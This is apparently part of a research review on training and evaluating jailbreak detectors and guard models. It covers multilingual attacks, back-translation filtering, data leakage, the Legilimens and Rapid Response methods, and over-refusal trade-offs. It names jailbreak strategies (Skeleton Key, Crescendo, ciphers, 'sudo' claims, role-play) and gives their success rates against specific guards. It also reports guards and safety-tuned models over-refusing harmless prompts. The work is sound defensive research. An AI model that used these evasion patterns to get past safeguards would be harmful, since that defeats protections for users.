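The choice of languages could raise or lower the figure. A model may have had less safety training in Telugu than in English, but it may also understand Telugu less well. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, ran the same attacks on six models in ten languages. The table shows the share of 200 harmful requests that got an unsafe answer under one of these attacks, a prompt template with rules against refusing and an added string of characters.

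| Model | English | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 82.0% | 37.5% | 38.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% | 13.0% | 47.5% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 47.5% | 87.5% | 85.5% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 94.5% | 72.5% | 81.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 85.5% | 72.5% | 58.0% |

The attack became stronger in all three languages on the first three models and weaker on the other three. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that translated attacks sent as a single message were ineffective against commercial models, and that poor translation limited success.

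Atil and colleagues also sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak. Llama 3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 6.0% of them in English, 54.0% in Bengali and 50.0% in Telugu. With a model like this, a translated jailbreak could pass the harmfulness test even if its framing had stopped working, because the model would often have answered the bare request. A control that sent each translated request without its framing would show which ones the model answers anyway. This would be less of a problem with GPT-4o, which gave unsafe answers to between 4.0% and 8.0% of the bare requests in these languages.

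The 36% is only indirect evidence for someone who wants to train on English back-translations of jailbreaks. The pipeline should have produced about 8,100 of these, but the harmfulness test used only the foreign-language versions.

### Whether filtering improved the detector

MLJailDe is built on DeBERTa, a pretrained text encoder much smaller than a chat model. Jiang and colleagues trained it with a weighted sum of two losses,

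L = 0.55 L_dist + 0.45 L_wce.

L_dist pulls together the internal representations of prompts with the same label and pushes the two classes apart, regardless of language. L_wce is an ordinary classification loss that weights each class inversely to its size. The weighting is necessary because the filter removed so many jailbreaks. The original set was balanced, but the filtered set has 1.8 times as many benign prompts as jailbreaks, so an error on a jailbreak counts 1.8 times as much as one on a benign prompt.

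They trained the same detector on three versions of the data to measure the filter's effect. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that the detector flags. The last two columns are reconstructed from those scores and the size of the test set.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreaks missed, of 330 | Benign prompts flagged, of 330 |
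|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.972 | 0.106 | 0.191 | 295 | 1 |
| Unfiltered translations | 0.950 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 5 | 17 |
| Filtered translations | 0.997 | 0.973 | 0.985 | 9 | 1 |

Adding translations greatly improved detection. The detector trained only on English caught 35 jailbreaks, barely more than the 30 English ones in the test set. The training method was partly responsible, because the same encoder trained on English with an ordinary loss reached a recall of 0.473. The filtered translations still raised that simpler detector's F1 from 0.635 to 0.968. They also improved three of the four larger language models that Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned as detectors, but made Qwen2.5-14B slightly worse.

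The benefit of filtering is much smaller and less certain. Jiang and colleagues repeated the filtered training five times and obtained F1 scores of 0.985, 0.969, 0.966, 0.971 and 0.974. The mean is 0.973, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.964 to 0.982. The 0.985 in the comparison is the best of the five runs, and the unfiltered score of 0.967 falls inside the interval. They report only one score for the unfiltered data. If unfiltered runs vary as much as filtered ones, the gap of 0.006 between that score and the filtered mean is smaller than the standard error of the difference.

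The filter may still have changed the kind of error the detector makes. All five filtered runs had higher precision than the unfiltered run (0.970 or more, against 0.950) and lower recall (0.979 or less, against 0.985). For a guard, fewer false alarms can be worth a few more missed attacks, since harmless prompts far outnumber jailbreaks in normal use. But the comparison does not isolate the cause of the change. If the unfiltered set kept a translation for every pair, it was larger as well as noisier, and it had equal numbers of jailbreaks and benign prompts. The filter also removed texts for two faults, a changed meaning and a failed attack. Jiang and colleagues did not train on data that had passed only the meaning check, so the test of whether attacks worked may not have contributed to the gain in precision.

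The test set adds further uncertainty because its 330 jailbreaks are versions of only 30 seeds, and the five runs varied the training but not the seeds. The score also depended on when training stopped. F1 on the test set peaked at 0.985 after 11 passes through the training data and fell to 0.911 two passes later. Since the peak equals the reported score, Jiang and colleagues may have used the test results to choose the stopping point, which would make the score too high.

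They also left out one language at a time, trained the detector on the rest and tested it on the missing one. F1 averaged 0.971 and was lowest for Burmese, at 0.877. A detector trained on several translations of a template can therefore often recognise it in another language. This is good evidence that the detector generalises to held-out rewordings, but not that it generalises to held-out strategies, because the training data probably included the same templates in other languages.

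### Keeping or dropping attacks that fail

The filter discards every translated jailbreak that fails on the target model. Whether that is sensible depends on what the data will train.

A guard that flags harmful intent can still learn from failed attacks, because their wording may resemble that of attacks that work. Dropping failures also discards data, in this case up to 64% of the possible jailbreak translations. The argument for dropping them is that a guard loses little by missing an attack that the model behind it would refuse anyway, a point Piet and colleagues make about their monitoring system. They also let their prompt detector label unsuccessful attempts either way.

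Their error analysis, however, shows that a jailbreak that fails with one request may still work with others. They paired each jailbreak with ten new harmful requests from different categories and counted how many categories of harm appeared in the answers. Some jailbreaks that had failed with their original request scored high, so the framing was strong and the original request was a poor test of it. The MLJailDe filter tests each translated jailbreak only with the request it already contains, so it would drop such cases.

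It is also unclear how much MLJailDe learns about intent. The detector reads at most 512 tokens, while the prompts in its speed test averaged 1,526. Many templates in the source dataset put the harmful request at the end. If the software cut long prompts after the first 512 tokens, as is common, the detector's input often contained only the framing. A translation whose framing no longer works would then be a doubtful training example.

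The case for dropping failed jailbreaks is stronger in refusal training. In simplified terms, training on a refusal reduces the loss −log q, where q is the probability the model already assigns to refusing. The loss is about 0.01 at q = 0.99 and about 0.69 at q = 0.5, so training on a prompt that the model reliably refuses changes the model very little. *NeuroBreak* (2025) follows this logic and pairs only successful jailbreaks with refusals.

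Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured the strength of attacks more carefully. They sampled 64 answers from Llama-3-8B to each of 5,000 adversarial prompts, and three guard models voted on whether each answer was harmful. They dropped the 2,607 prompts that never produced a harmful answer, because the model had nothing to learn from them, and the five that always did, because those left no safe answer to train on. They then compared training on the hardest half of the remaining prompts with training on a random half. Both training sets also contained an equal number of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, each with a helpful answer.

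| Model | Adversarial training prompts | ASR | Refusal of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Random half | 7.9% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Hardest half | 5.1% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (original model) | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Random half | 6.8% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Hardest half | 3.4% | 66.2% |

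Stronger attacks made the models safer but also increased over-refusal, so the weaker prompts in the random half were not simply worse training data. The experiment did not include prompts that never succeeded, and these might help in a way the loss formula does not capture. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on ordinary harmless prompts alone, its ASR on a set of clearly harmful requests rose from 1.1% to 6.8%. Fine-tuning can evidently weaken existing refusals, and including some prompts that the model already refuses might help preserve them.

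Their 64 answers per prompt also show that a quick test can miss attacks that work only occasionally. Of the 1,194 easier prompts they kept for Llama-3-8B, 39% succeeded exactly once in 64 tries. A test with a single answer would miss an attack with that success rate about 98% of the time. If the MLJailDe filter used one answer per translation, many of the attacks it discarded may still work some of the time.

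The choice of target model matters just as much. In refusal training, developers test the model they are about to train, so its failures are the right ones to look for. MLJailDe is meant to work in front of any language model, but its pipeline tests jailbreaks on only one. Atil and colleagues found an attack that never succeeded in English on Claude Sonnet 4 but succeeded on 99.0% of requests on Qwen2.5-7B. If the filter had tested attacks on Sonnet 4, it would have discarded that one, and a guard protecting Qwen would have lost a useful training example. To train a guard for several models, developers would need to test attacks on each model or keep every attack whose meaning survived back-translation.

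## Detectors trained on paraphrased and back-translated attacks

A detector trained on reworded attacks can score well either because it has learned what attacks have in common or because its test prompts closely resemble its training prompts. To tell these explanations apart, a reader needs to know how the developers chose the test prompts and whether they also trained a detector without the rewordings.

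### Paraphrases in Redwood Research's injury classifier

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a classifier on machine-written paraphrases. The goal was to stop a story generator from ever injuring a character. The generator reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth, which the classifier rejects if it introduces an injury. An attack is a passage that introduces an injury but gets a low injury score. These attacks are not jailbreaks, but the classifier's job resembles a guard model's, because both must catch one kind of harmful text however an adversary words it.

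In the first of three rounds of attack collection, contractors wrote passages by hand. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors edited passages with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

| Source of training passages | Passages | Labelled injurious | Injurious passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction with generated endings | 166,210 | 10% | about 16,600 |
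| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% | about 690 |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% | about 2,600 |
| Edited with the tool | 4,904 | 62% | about 3,000 |

Paraphrases made up two thirds of the attack data and about 41% of its injurious passages, but only about 7.5% of all the training data. Every classifier trained on 166,210 passages in total, with attacks replacing some of the ordinary fan fiction.

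The paraphrases were looser than those in the jailbreak experiments. GPT-3 was instructed to change names and details but keep the key events, especially any injury in the last sentence. In one example from the instruction, Ed and Eddy's fight with a tentacled creature becomes Annie and John's fight with a squid.

For each hand-written passage, the team generated paraphrases until the current classifier had accepted five to ten of them as harmless. Human labellers then read only the accepted paraphrases. This produced labelled data faster because checking a passage takes much less time than writing one, as Ziegler explained to Filan (2022) in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*.

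The human check was essential, since the labellers found an injury in only 21% of the paraphrases. A developer who had labelled them all "injurious" would have been wrong about 79% of them. This doesn't mean that paraphrasing removed most of the injuries. Only 46% of the hand-written passages carried the label in the first place, and the filter then favoured harmless text. Suppose that every paraphrase kept its seed's label, and that the classifier accepted 30% of the injurious paraphrases and 97% of the harmless ones. The injurious share of the accepted paraphrases would be

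(0.46 × 0.30) / (0.46 × 0.30 + 0.54 × 0.97) ≈ 21%.

Keeping only the prompts a detector does not flag therefore collects both its mistakes and the prompts it was right to accept. The MLJailDe filter avoided this problem for jailbreaks by requiring each one to produce a harmful answer.

Training on all three kinds of attack roughly doubled the time contractors needed to fool the classifier. With the editing tool, the average rose from 13 to 26 minutes per successful attack. Without it, the average rose from 20 to 44 minutes, though the 95% confidence interval for the 44-minute average is 31 to 67 minutes.

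These times don't isolate the effect of the paraphrases, but another comparison partly does. Ziegler and colleagues trained four classifiers, adding one source of attacks each time, and each classifier took contractors using the tool longer to fool than the one before. Adding paraphrases to the hand-written attacks therefore seems to have helped. The total amount of training data was fixed, so more data can't explain the improvement. However, the classifier trained with paraphrases was also slightly stricter and wrongly rejected 27.8% of harmless endings, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor. The experiment also doesn't show whether paraphrases help more than the same number of newly written attacks.

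Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* is more pessimistic than the paper. The team suspected that much of the gain came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of the attacks it had trained on, without becoming more robust to other attacks. After publication, a colleague took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character plainly dies, but the classifier rated it 0.10% likely to be injurious.

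The classifier had also learned little from the attacks. With an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it accepted more than 99% of the tool-edited passages in the validation set. It caught attacks because the team had set the cut-off at about 0.2%, which also made it reject roughly a quarter of harmless endings. A chat service could hardly use a classifier with that false-positive rate. On ordinary generated text, the baseline classifier, which had trained on no attacks, missed only two of 2,447 injurious endings at its strict cut-off, and adding the attack data brought no measurable improvement.

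### Random splits and leakage

Hawkins and colleagues trained their jailbreak detector on prompts back-translated through Spanish and then altered with synonyms. Their best model was a fine-tuned BERT with 110 million parameters. They randomly split the data into training and test sets 30 times, trained a new detector each time, and got a mean AUC (area under the curve) of 0.997. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random jailbreak higher than a random ordinary prompt, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

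The detector caught 98.3% of the test jailbreaks and classified 98.4% of all prompts correctly. Since those figures are nearly equal, it must have wrongly flagged about 1.6% of ordinary prompts.

The test was fairly easy. A model that used only weighted word counts reached an AUC of 0.986 and caught 95.7% of jailbreaks. Jailbreaks in these collections evidently use distinctive vocabulary. Many mention OpenAI, for example, which ordinary prompts seldom do.

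Hawkins and colleagues do not quantify how much the augmentation contributed. They saw an improvement in early experiments but give no numbers for it, and they report no result for a detector trained on the original prompts alone.

They also do not state whether they reworded the prompts before or after splitting them. All 13 non-zero counts in their breakdown of jailbreaks by tactic are even, ranging from 2 to 112. If odd and even counts were equally likely, the chance of this would be about 1 in 8,000. The pattern would arise if every prompt in the collection appeared with one reworded copy, which would mean the rewording came before the split. Duplicate records from merging collections could also produce it, so the order remains uncertain.

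The order matters because of leakage, which occurs when the training data contain information about the test examples that the detector would not have in use. Suppose a developer has five versions of every seed, the original and four rewordings, and assigns each one separately to training with probability 80% or to testing with probability 20%. A test prompt has no sibling in training only if its four siblings all went to the test set as well. The share of test prompts with at least one sibling in training is therefore

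1 − 0.2⁴ = 0.9984,

or 99.8%. With only one rewording per seed, the share is still 80%.

A detector that catches every jailbreak with a sibling in the training set, but only 60% of jailbreaks from new seeds, would score 99.9% on a random split of the five-version dataset. Repeating the random split 30 times would not expose the problem, because every split would leak in the same way and produce a similar score that is too high.

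The remedy is to split the data by seed. The developer assigns each original attack to training or testing before rewording it, so that all its versions stay on the same side. Seeds that are edited copies of one another should also stay together, because people share and adapt jailbreak templates. For example, 76 templates supplied most of the jailbreaks behind MLJailDe. Any data used to choose a cut-off or a stopping point should be split the same way.

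Even with a split by seed, a detector can learn the translator's typical phrasing if the same translator rewords both the training and test prompts. This is worst when a developer back-translates only the jailbreaks, because the phrasing then reveals the label. Rewording harmless prompts in the same way removes that shortcut, and using a different tool for the test prompts shows whether the detector relied on the first tool's style.

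Reworded test sets are also less informative than their size suggests. If a detector catches one version of a jailbreak, it will probably catch the others, so five versions provide less evidence than five unrelated attacks. Survey statisticians handle the same problem when they interview several members of one household. They calculate an effective sample size,

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where n is the number of test prompts, m is the number of versions of each seed, and r is the correlation between the detector's results on two versions of the same seed. If the results are unrelated, r is 0 and n_eff equals n. If the detector always catches either all versions or none, r is 1 and n_eff equals the number of seeds.

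For example, 200 seeds in five versions make 1,000 test prompts. If r is 0.8, these are equivalent to 1,000/4.2, or about 238, independent prompts. The margin of error around a detection rate of 95% is then about 2.8 percentage points, twice the 1.4 points for 1,000 independent prompts. Doubling the versions per seed to ten would raise the effective sample size only to 244, whereas doubling the seeds would raise it to 476. The 330 test jailbreaks for MLJailDe are 30 seeds in 11 languages, so they would be equivalent to 55 independent prompts if r were 0.5.

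### Holding out a whole strategy

The harder test that Hawkins and colleagues ran, on held-out strategies, left one tactic at a time out of the training data.

| Tactic absent from training | Share of jailbreaks detected |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to act as a superior model | 100% |
| Claiming administrator ("sudo") access | 100% |
| Playing a character | 96% |
| Simulating a jailbroken model | 96% |
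| Appealing to ethics | 92% |

The administrator, superior-model and simulated-jailbreak tactics are closely related, and Hawkins and colleagues say that training on two of them probably helped the detector recognise the third. They consider ethical appeals the most distinct of the five tactics, and the detector missed more of these than of any other. The 92% for ethical appeals is therefore the best guide to how the detector would handle a new strategy, though it may still be too high.

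One reason is that software assigned most of the tactic labels. The team labelled a small set by hand, trained a BERT classifier for each tactic, and used the classifiers to label the rest. They report an accuracy above 80%. If a tactic has 100 examples and its classifier misses 20, those 20 stay in the training data while the other 80 are used to test the detector on a supposedly unfamiliar tactic. Accuracy is also a poor measure for rare tactics. If 5% of jailbreaks use a tactic, a classifier that labels every jailbreak as not using it is 95% accurate but finds none of them.

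Many jailbreaks also combine tactics, and the labelling scheme allowed several labels per prompt. A prompt that appeals to ethics may also ask the model to play a character, a tactic the detector has seen in training, so the detector could catch the prompt without recognising the ethical appeal. Finally, if the dataset contained reworded copies and a labelling classifier gave a seed prompt and its copy different labels, one could end up in the training set and the other in the test set.

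A cleaner version of this experiment would use human labels and test only on jailbreaks that share no tactic with the training data. It would also compare runs with and without augmentation to measure the effect of rewording. Hawkins and colleagues ran the experiment once per tactic and do not report a run without augmentation, so their detection rates measure the detector as a whole rather than the effect of rewording.

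### Rewriting plain requests as jailbreaks

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Legilimens*, compared detectors trained with and without rewritten prompts. Their detector is a small neural network that takes as input the internal activations of the chat model it protects (the host model). Because the host model has already processed the text, the check adds only about 0.003 milliseconds per query.

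LLaMA 2 rewrote 20% of the unsafe training prompts as jailbreaks, using a list of known tactics such as role-play. This added a framing to a plain harmful request, whereas paraphrase and back-translation reword an existing jailbreak.

They first tested the detector on conversations that combined harmful requests with jailbreak templates absent from training. Half of the test set was ordinary, harmless instructions.

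| Host model | Accuracy without rewritten prompts | Accuracy with rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3 | 96.8% | 98.2% |
| LLaMA 2 | 94.7% | 97.3% |
| Falcon | 95.4% | 98.8% |
| Dolly | 85.6% | 94.0% |
| Vicuna | 89.6% | 93.9% |

Accuracy rose for all five hosts, by between 1.4 and 8.4 percentage points, and errors fell by more than 40% for each.

Wu and colleagues also ran PAIR and TAP against Vicuna on 30 requests from one collection and 50 from another, allowing up to 60 attempts per request for PAIR and 70 for TAP. The table shows ASR after people checked the automatic judge's decisions.

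| Attack | Requests | Vicuna alone | Detector trained without rewritten prompts | Detector trained with rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 30 | 73% | 37% | 3% |
| PAIR | 50 | 100% | 62% | 10% |
| TAP | 30 | 87% | 37% | 3% |
| TAP | 50 | 94% | 62% | 16% |

Even in the smaller collection, rewriting reduced successful attacks from 11 of 30 to 1 of 30, a difference too large to attribute to chance. This is much stronger evidence than a score on a random split, because the attacks were new and the attacking programs could adapt.

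The experiment shows that having some jailbreaks in the training data is far better than having none. The underlying training data appear to have contained plain harmful questions and harmless instructions but no jailbreaks, so the rewritten prompts would have been the detector's first examples of a harmful request inside a framing. This leaves open whether a developer who already has a collection of jailbreaks should multiply it. The benefit of adding five paraphrases of each one could be much smaller.

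The test templates were new, but some of their tactics were not. The instructions given to LLaMA 2 listed tactics from earlier surveys of jailbreaks, and three of the four groups of test templates (pretending, shifting attention and claiming special privileges) come from the same kind of classification. The fourth group changed the form of the text, for example by encoding it or splitting it into pieces. The detector was least accurate on this group for all five hosts, with accuracy between 84.9% and 97.3%.

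The false-positive rates, from 0.3% to 1.9%, could also be higher in real use, because the harmless prompts in the test were ordinary instructions. A detector that flagged every role-play prompt would still do well on this test, but it would wrongly flag users who enjoy interactive fiction. Adding harmless prompts with jailbreak-like framings to the test would show whether the rewritten training data had caused over-refusal.

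### Public benchmarks and newly written attacks

A developer can split a public dataset correctly and still overestimate a guard's performance if the guard was trained on the same prompts or similar ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, looked for signs of this in ten openly available guard models. He tested them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets, including human-written jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023, and on 145 prompts written for the study. Many of the new prompts present a request as corporate security work or academic research.

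Every guard was less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that benchmark scores can be misleading and that developers should judge guards mainly by how well they generalise.

The comparison between the two sets is distorted because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, against only 10 of the new ones. A guard that lets almost everything through therefore scores higher on the public prompts, even if it detects harmful prompts equally well in both sets. The last two columns below, reconstructed from the accuracy figures for harmful and harmless prompts, remove this effect. Their ranges cover every possible result on the 10 harmless new prompts. The paper's counts of harmless prompts by source add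 up to 100 more than its total. The reconstruction uses the total because it agrees with the reported accuracies.

| Guard model | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
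| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | about 48% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | about 49% | 19–26% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | about 59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | about 33% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

For the three strongest guards, most of the gap remains. Qwen3Guard detected about nine in ten harmful public prompts but only about a third of the new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B detected roughly a fifth of harmful prompts in either set, so its reported gap of 26 points disappears. The guards that looked best on public data therefore got much worse on new attacks, but the claim that every guard did is too broad.

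The correction also weakens the case for ranking guards by the size of the gap. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B has a small gap because it handled only about half of the harmful prompts correctly in each set. It also got about a third of harmless prompts wrong. In 11.1% of cases, it wrote a substantive response to the prompt instead of classifying it, and Nemotron-Safety-8B did the same in 13.6% of cases.

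It is unclear why the strongest guards did so much worse. They may have trained on the public prompts, but Young acknowledges that his results cannot prove it. The new prompts also differ from the public ones in wording, tactic and how openly they ask for something harmful. One example he gives is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?", which many people would consider reasonable. A guard that lets it through may be applying a narrower definition of harm. He also wrote the new prompts to test attack styles that he expected to succeed. There are 145 of them, so the margin of error is about eight percentage points.

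Paraphrasing could help separate these explanations. If a guard detects a public jailbreak but misses paraphrases that keep the same request and tactic, its detection depends on the wording. If it detects the paraphrases and misses only the newly written attacks, those misses are more likely due to the unfamiliar tactics or the less obvious harm.

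## Generating variants of newly observed attacks: the Rapid Response benchmark

When developers discover a new kind of jailbreak, they may have only one example of it. Paraphrasing that example gives them many wordings of the same harmful request, while jailbreak proliferation gives them many different harmful requests disguised in the same way. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced jailbreak proliferation and measured how well it prepares safeguards for further attacks of the same kind.

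Rapid Response proposes that developers watch for new jailbreaks and update their safeguards quickly, because no defence yet stops every jailbreak and attackers have publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release. A guard model is easier to update than the language model it protects. As Piet and colleagues point out, retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, so its safety training can lag months behind the latest jailbreaks.

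### How proliferation differs from paraphrase

Peng and colleagues made the variants by giving Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model, one observed jailbreak and a new harmful request. The model first summarised the jailbreak's strategy, then wrote a prompt that applied the same strategy and structure to the new request. They made 1,000 attempts per strategy, spread evenly over different requests.

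Suppose the observed prompt asks the model to play a grumpy old baker and explain how long to knead dough. A paraphrase might call the baker bad-tempered, but it would still ask about dough. A proliferated variant might ask the model to play a weary old gardener and explain how often to water tomatoes. If a prompt has a strategy s, a request r and a wording w, the two methods do the following:

paraphrase: (s, r, w) → (s, r, w′)

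proliferation: (s, r, w) → (s, r′, w″)

A guard trained only on paraphrases of one jailbreak can fit its training data by recognising the topic of the request. Variants about hundreds of topics share only the strategy, so training on them is more likely to teach the guard to recognise the strategy. However, their labels are less certain. A careful paraphrase of a harmful request is still harmful, but a variant is harmful only if the language model writes the new request into it.

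### Six strategies and their unseen variants

The benchmark uses six published attack strategies. Peng and colleagues created a modified version of each to imitate an attacker who adapts a known jailbreak after a developer starts blocking it.

| Strategy | Version in training | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model writes and refines a prompt in ordinary prose | Also translates, misspells or garbles some words |
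| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks for a warning label in place of a refusal | Adds an instruction about how the answer should begin |
| Many-shot | Shows the model many examples of compliance | Shows it more examples |
| Crescendo | Moves a conversation gradually towards a harmful subject | Encodes the user's messages |
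| Cipher | Encodes the request in a Caesar cipher or as character codes | Encodes it in Morse code |

The Rapid Response benchmark applies every strategy to 100 harmful requests for training, another 100 for testing the same strategies, and a third 100 for testing the unseen variants. No request appears in more than one set, so a defence cannot do well by memorising requests. The same-strategy test, however, shares its attack programs and templates with the training set.

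The three target models were GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For each, a guard model called Llama Guard 2 checked prompts before the target answered. A separate classifier based on Llama-3-70B judged whether the answers were harmful. Many-shot attacks never worked on GPT-4o, so there was nothing to defend against in that case.

Peng and colleagues compared five defences, all of which use the observed jailbreaks and their variants:

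- **Fine-tuned guard:** further trains Llama Guard 2 on the attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts.
- **Regular expressions:** blocks any prompt that matches one of a collection of text patterns.
- **Embedding classifier:** runs a simple statistical classifier on numerical representations of the prompts.
- **Few-shot guard:** gives Llama Guard 2 the five most similar known attacks as examples when it checks a prompt.
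- **Defence prompt:** appends a short reminder, written to counter a similar known attack, to the user's prompt.

### Results from one example of each strategy

With one observed example per strategy, the fine-tuned guard reduced ASR by an average of 99.6% on the same strategies and 93.6% on the unseen variants. It did best on both tests. More observed examples generally made the defences stronger.

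The exact size of the reported 240-fold reduction is uncertain because so few attacks still succeeded. The same-strategy test used 100 requests, with six attack strategies on each of two targets and five on GPT-4o, for a total of 1,700 combinations. Even if all of them had originally succeeded, a 240-fold reduction would leave only about seven successes. A few more successes would make the factor much smaller, though the guard would still have blocked almost all the attacks.

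Regular expressions also did well on the same strategies, with more than a 15-fold reduction from one example each. They lost much more of their effectiveness on the unseen variants, probably because they match sequences of characters. For example, a pattern that looks for "grumpy old baker" misses "grumpy 0ld bak3r". Three of the six unseen variants alter the characters through misspelling or encoding, and the paraphrase-like change to ReNeLLM removes the table or program code that a pattern might have matched.

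The team's method for writing the patterns probably made them even narrower. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had up to five tries to write a pattern for each attack, and the team kept a pattern only if it matched that attack and none of the known harmless prompts they tested it on. A pattern that looks for distinctive phrases from the attack easily meets both conditions. Generating more variants adds more patterns, but the new patterns will look for the same phrases if the variants repeat them.

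The embedding classifier also lost much of its effectiveness on unseen variants. The fine-tuned and few-shot guards lost less, and the defence prompt sometimes worked better on unseen variants than on the original strategies.

Peng and colleagues checked for over-refusal with prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. Refusals rose under every defence, but only slightly for the fine-tuned guard. The team had set the guard's threshold so that the system refused as many harmless training prompts as before.

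This test is easier than it looks because the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, automatically filtered to remove inappropriate content. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning probably helped partly by adapting the guard to WildChat. If the guard now recognises WildChat prompts easily, its threshold can be strict without blocking many of them. It might still block harmless prompts that resemble the attacks, such as a programmer's request to complete a table or a puzzle fan's question in Morse code.

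### From 0 to 1,000 variants

The observed examples alone could explain the fine-tuned guard's success. To find out what the generated variants contributed, Peng and colleagues gave each defence one observed jailbreak per strategy and varied the number of generation attempts from 0 to 1,000. They averaged ASR over the same-strategy and unseen-variant tests.

| Defence | Effect of 1,000 variants on average ASR |
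|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard | Fell from 12% to about 1.3% |
| Regular expressions | Roughly halved |
| Embedding classifier | Roughly halved |
| Defence prompt | Barely changed |

In the condition with no variants, the researchers repeated the observed jailbreaks until the training set was as large as it would have been with 1,000 variants of each. This is a fair control for quantity. Without repetition, this guard would have trained on about six attacks and the comparison guard on about 6,000. The smaller set would have meant fewer weight updates and, if the number of harmless prompts stayed the same, an extreme class imbalance. Either difference could have explained a gain from variants. Repetition keeps the amount of training and the class balance the same, so only the content of the attacks changes.

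A developer without variants may still do better than the control suggests. Training on the same six prompts about a thousand times each encourages memorisation, and a developer with so few examples would probably stop training earlier. Peng and colleagues do not report a run with fewer repetitions.

Even so, one repeated example per strategy seems to have helped a great deal. Suppose the two test sets started with the same ASR, A, and the average reductions apply to it directly. The 1.3% that remained with 1,000 variants then gives

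A × (0.004 + 0.064) / 2 ≈ 1.3%,

so A was about 38%. On this rough estimate, the repeated examples reduced ASR from 38% to 12%, and the variants removed most of the remainder.

The generated variants probably also helped against unseen versions of the attacks, although the results for the two tests are not separated. The tests have equal numbers of requests, and the average ASR with 1,000 generated variants was 1.3%, so the ASR for unseen versions was at most 2.6%. In the control, it was at least 12% if unseen versions succeeded at least as often as the original strategies. Under that assumption, the ASR for unseen versions fell at least 4.6-fold.

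It is harder to tell which property of the generated prompts helped, because they contain new requests, new wording and sometimes slightly different framings. A run with 1,000 paraphrases of each observed jailbreak, all keeping the original request, would separate the benefit of new wording from that of new requests. Without such a run, the fall from 12% to 1.3% does not show how much paraphrase or back-translation would achieve.

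Peng and colleagues also varied the model that wrote the variants, using models with between 8 and 405 billion parameters. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest reduced the fine-tuned guard's ASR by about 40%, although not every step up helped. The other defences benefited little from stronger models. Increasing the number of variants from 0 to 1,000 reduced the fine-tuned guard's ASR by almost 90%, so a developer with a limited budget would do better to generate many variants with an adequate model than a few with the best one.

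### Variants that lost the harmful request

Peng and colleagues do not report testing whether the generated variants worked on a target model, or filtering out those that had lost their harmful intent. In their appendix, they report many unfaithful variants and give two examples. In one, the assigned request was for a dangerous device, but the variant asks for help building a device to warn a community in an emergency. In the other, an enciphered request to break into a network became a confused question about secure access.

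One of the three examples they present as faithful also departs from its assignment. The assigned request concerned identity theft, but the generated prompt asks for material about self-harm. The prompt is still correctly labeled harmful, so the mistake would not hurt a guard that only has to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. But it suggests that a person reading quickly can miss a changed request.

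The emergency-warning prompt is a more serious error under a strict definition of harm, because it teaches the guard to call a harmless request unsafe. But the prompt keeps the Skeleton Key framing, in which the user tells the model to relax its rules. A developer who wants to block that framing regardless of the request might accept the label. This is one reason noisy variants can still train an effective guard. Another is that the guard can learn the attack strategy from thousands of other examples.

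The MLJailDe pipeline, by contrast, checked whether variants kept their original meaning and still worked as attacks. For training a guard model, the missing check on intent is more worrying than the missing test of effectiveness, because failed attacks can still be useful examples. Comparing filtered and unfiltered variants would show how much each check matters, and testing on harmless prompts with attack-like framings would measure the effect of wrong labels.

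### How new the unseen variants are

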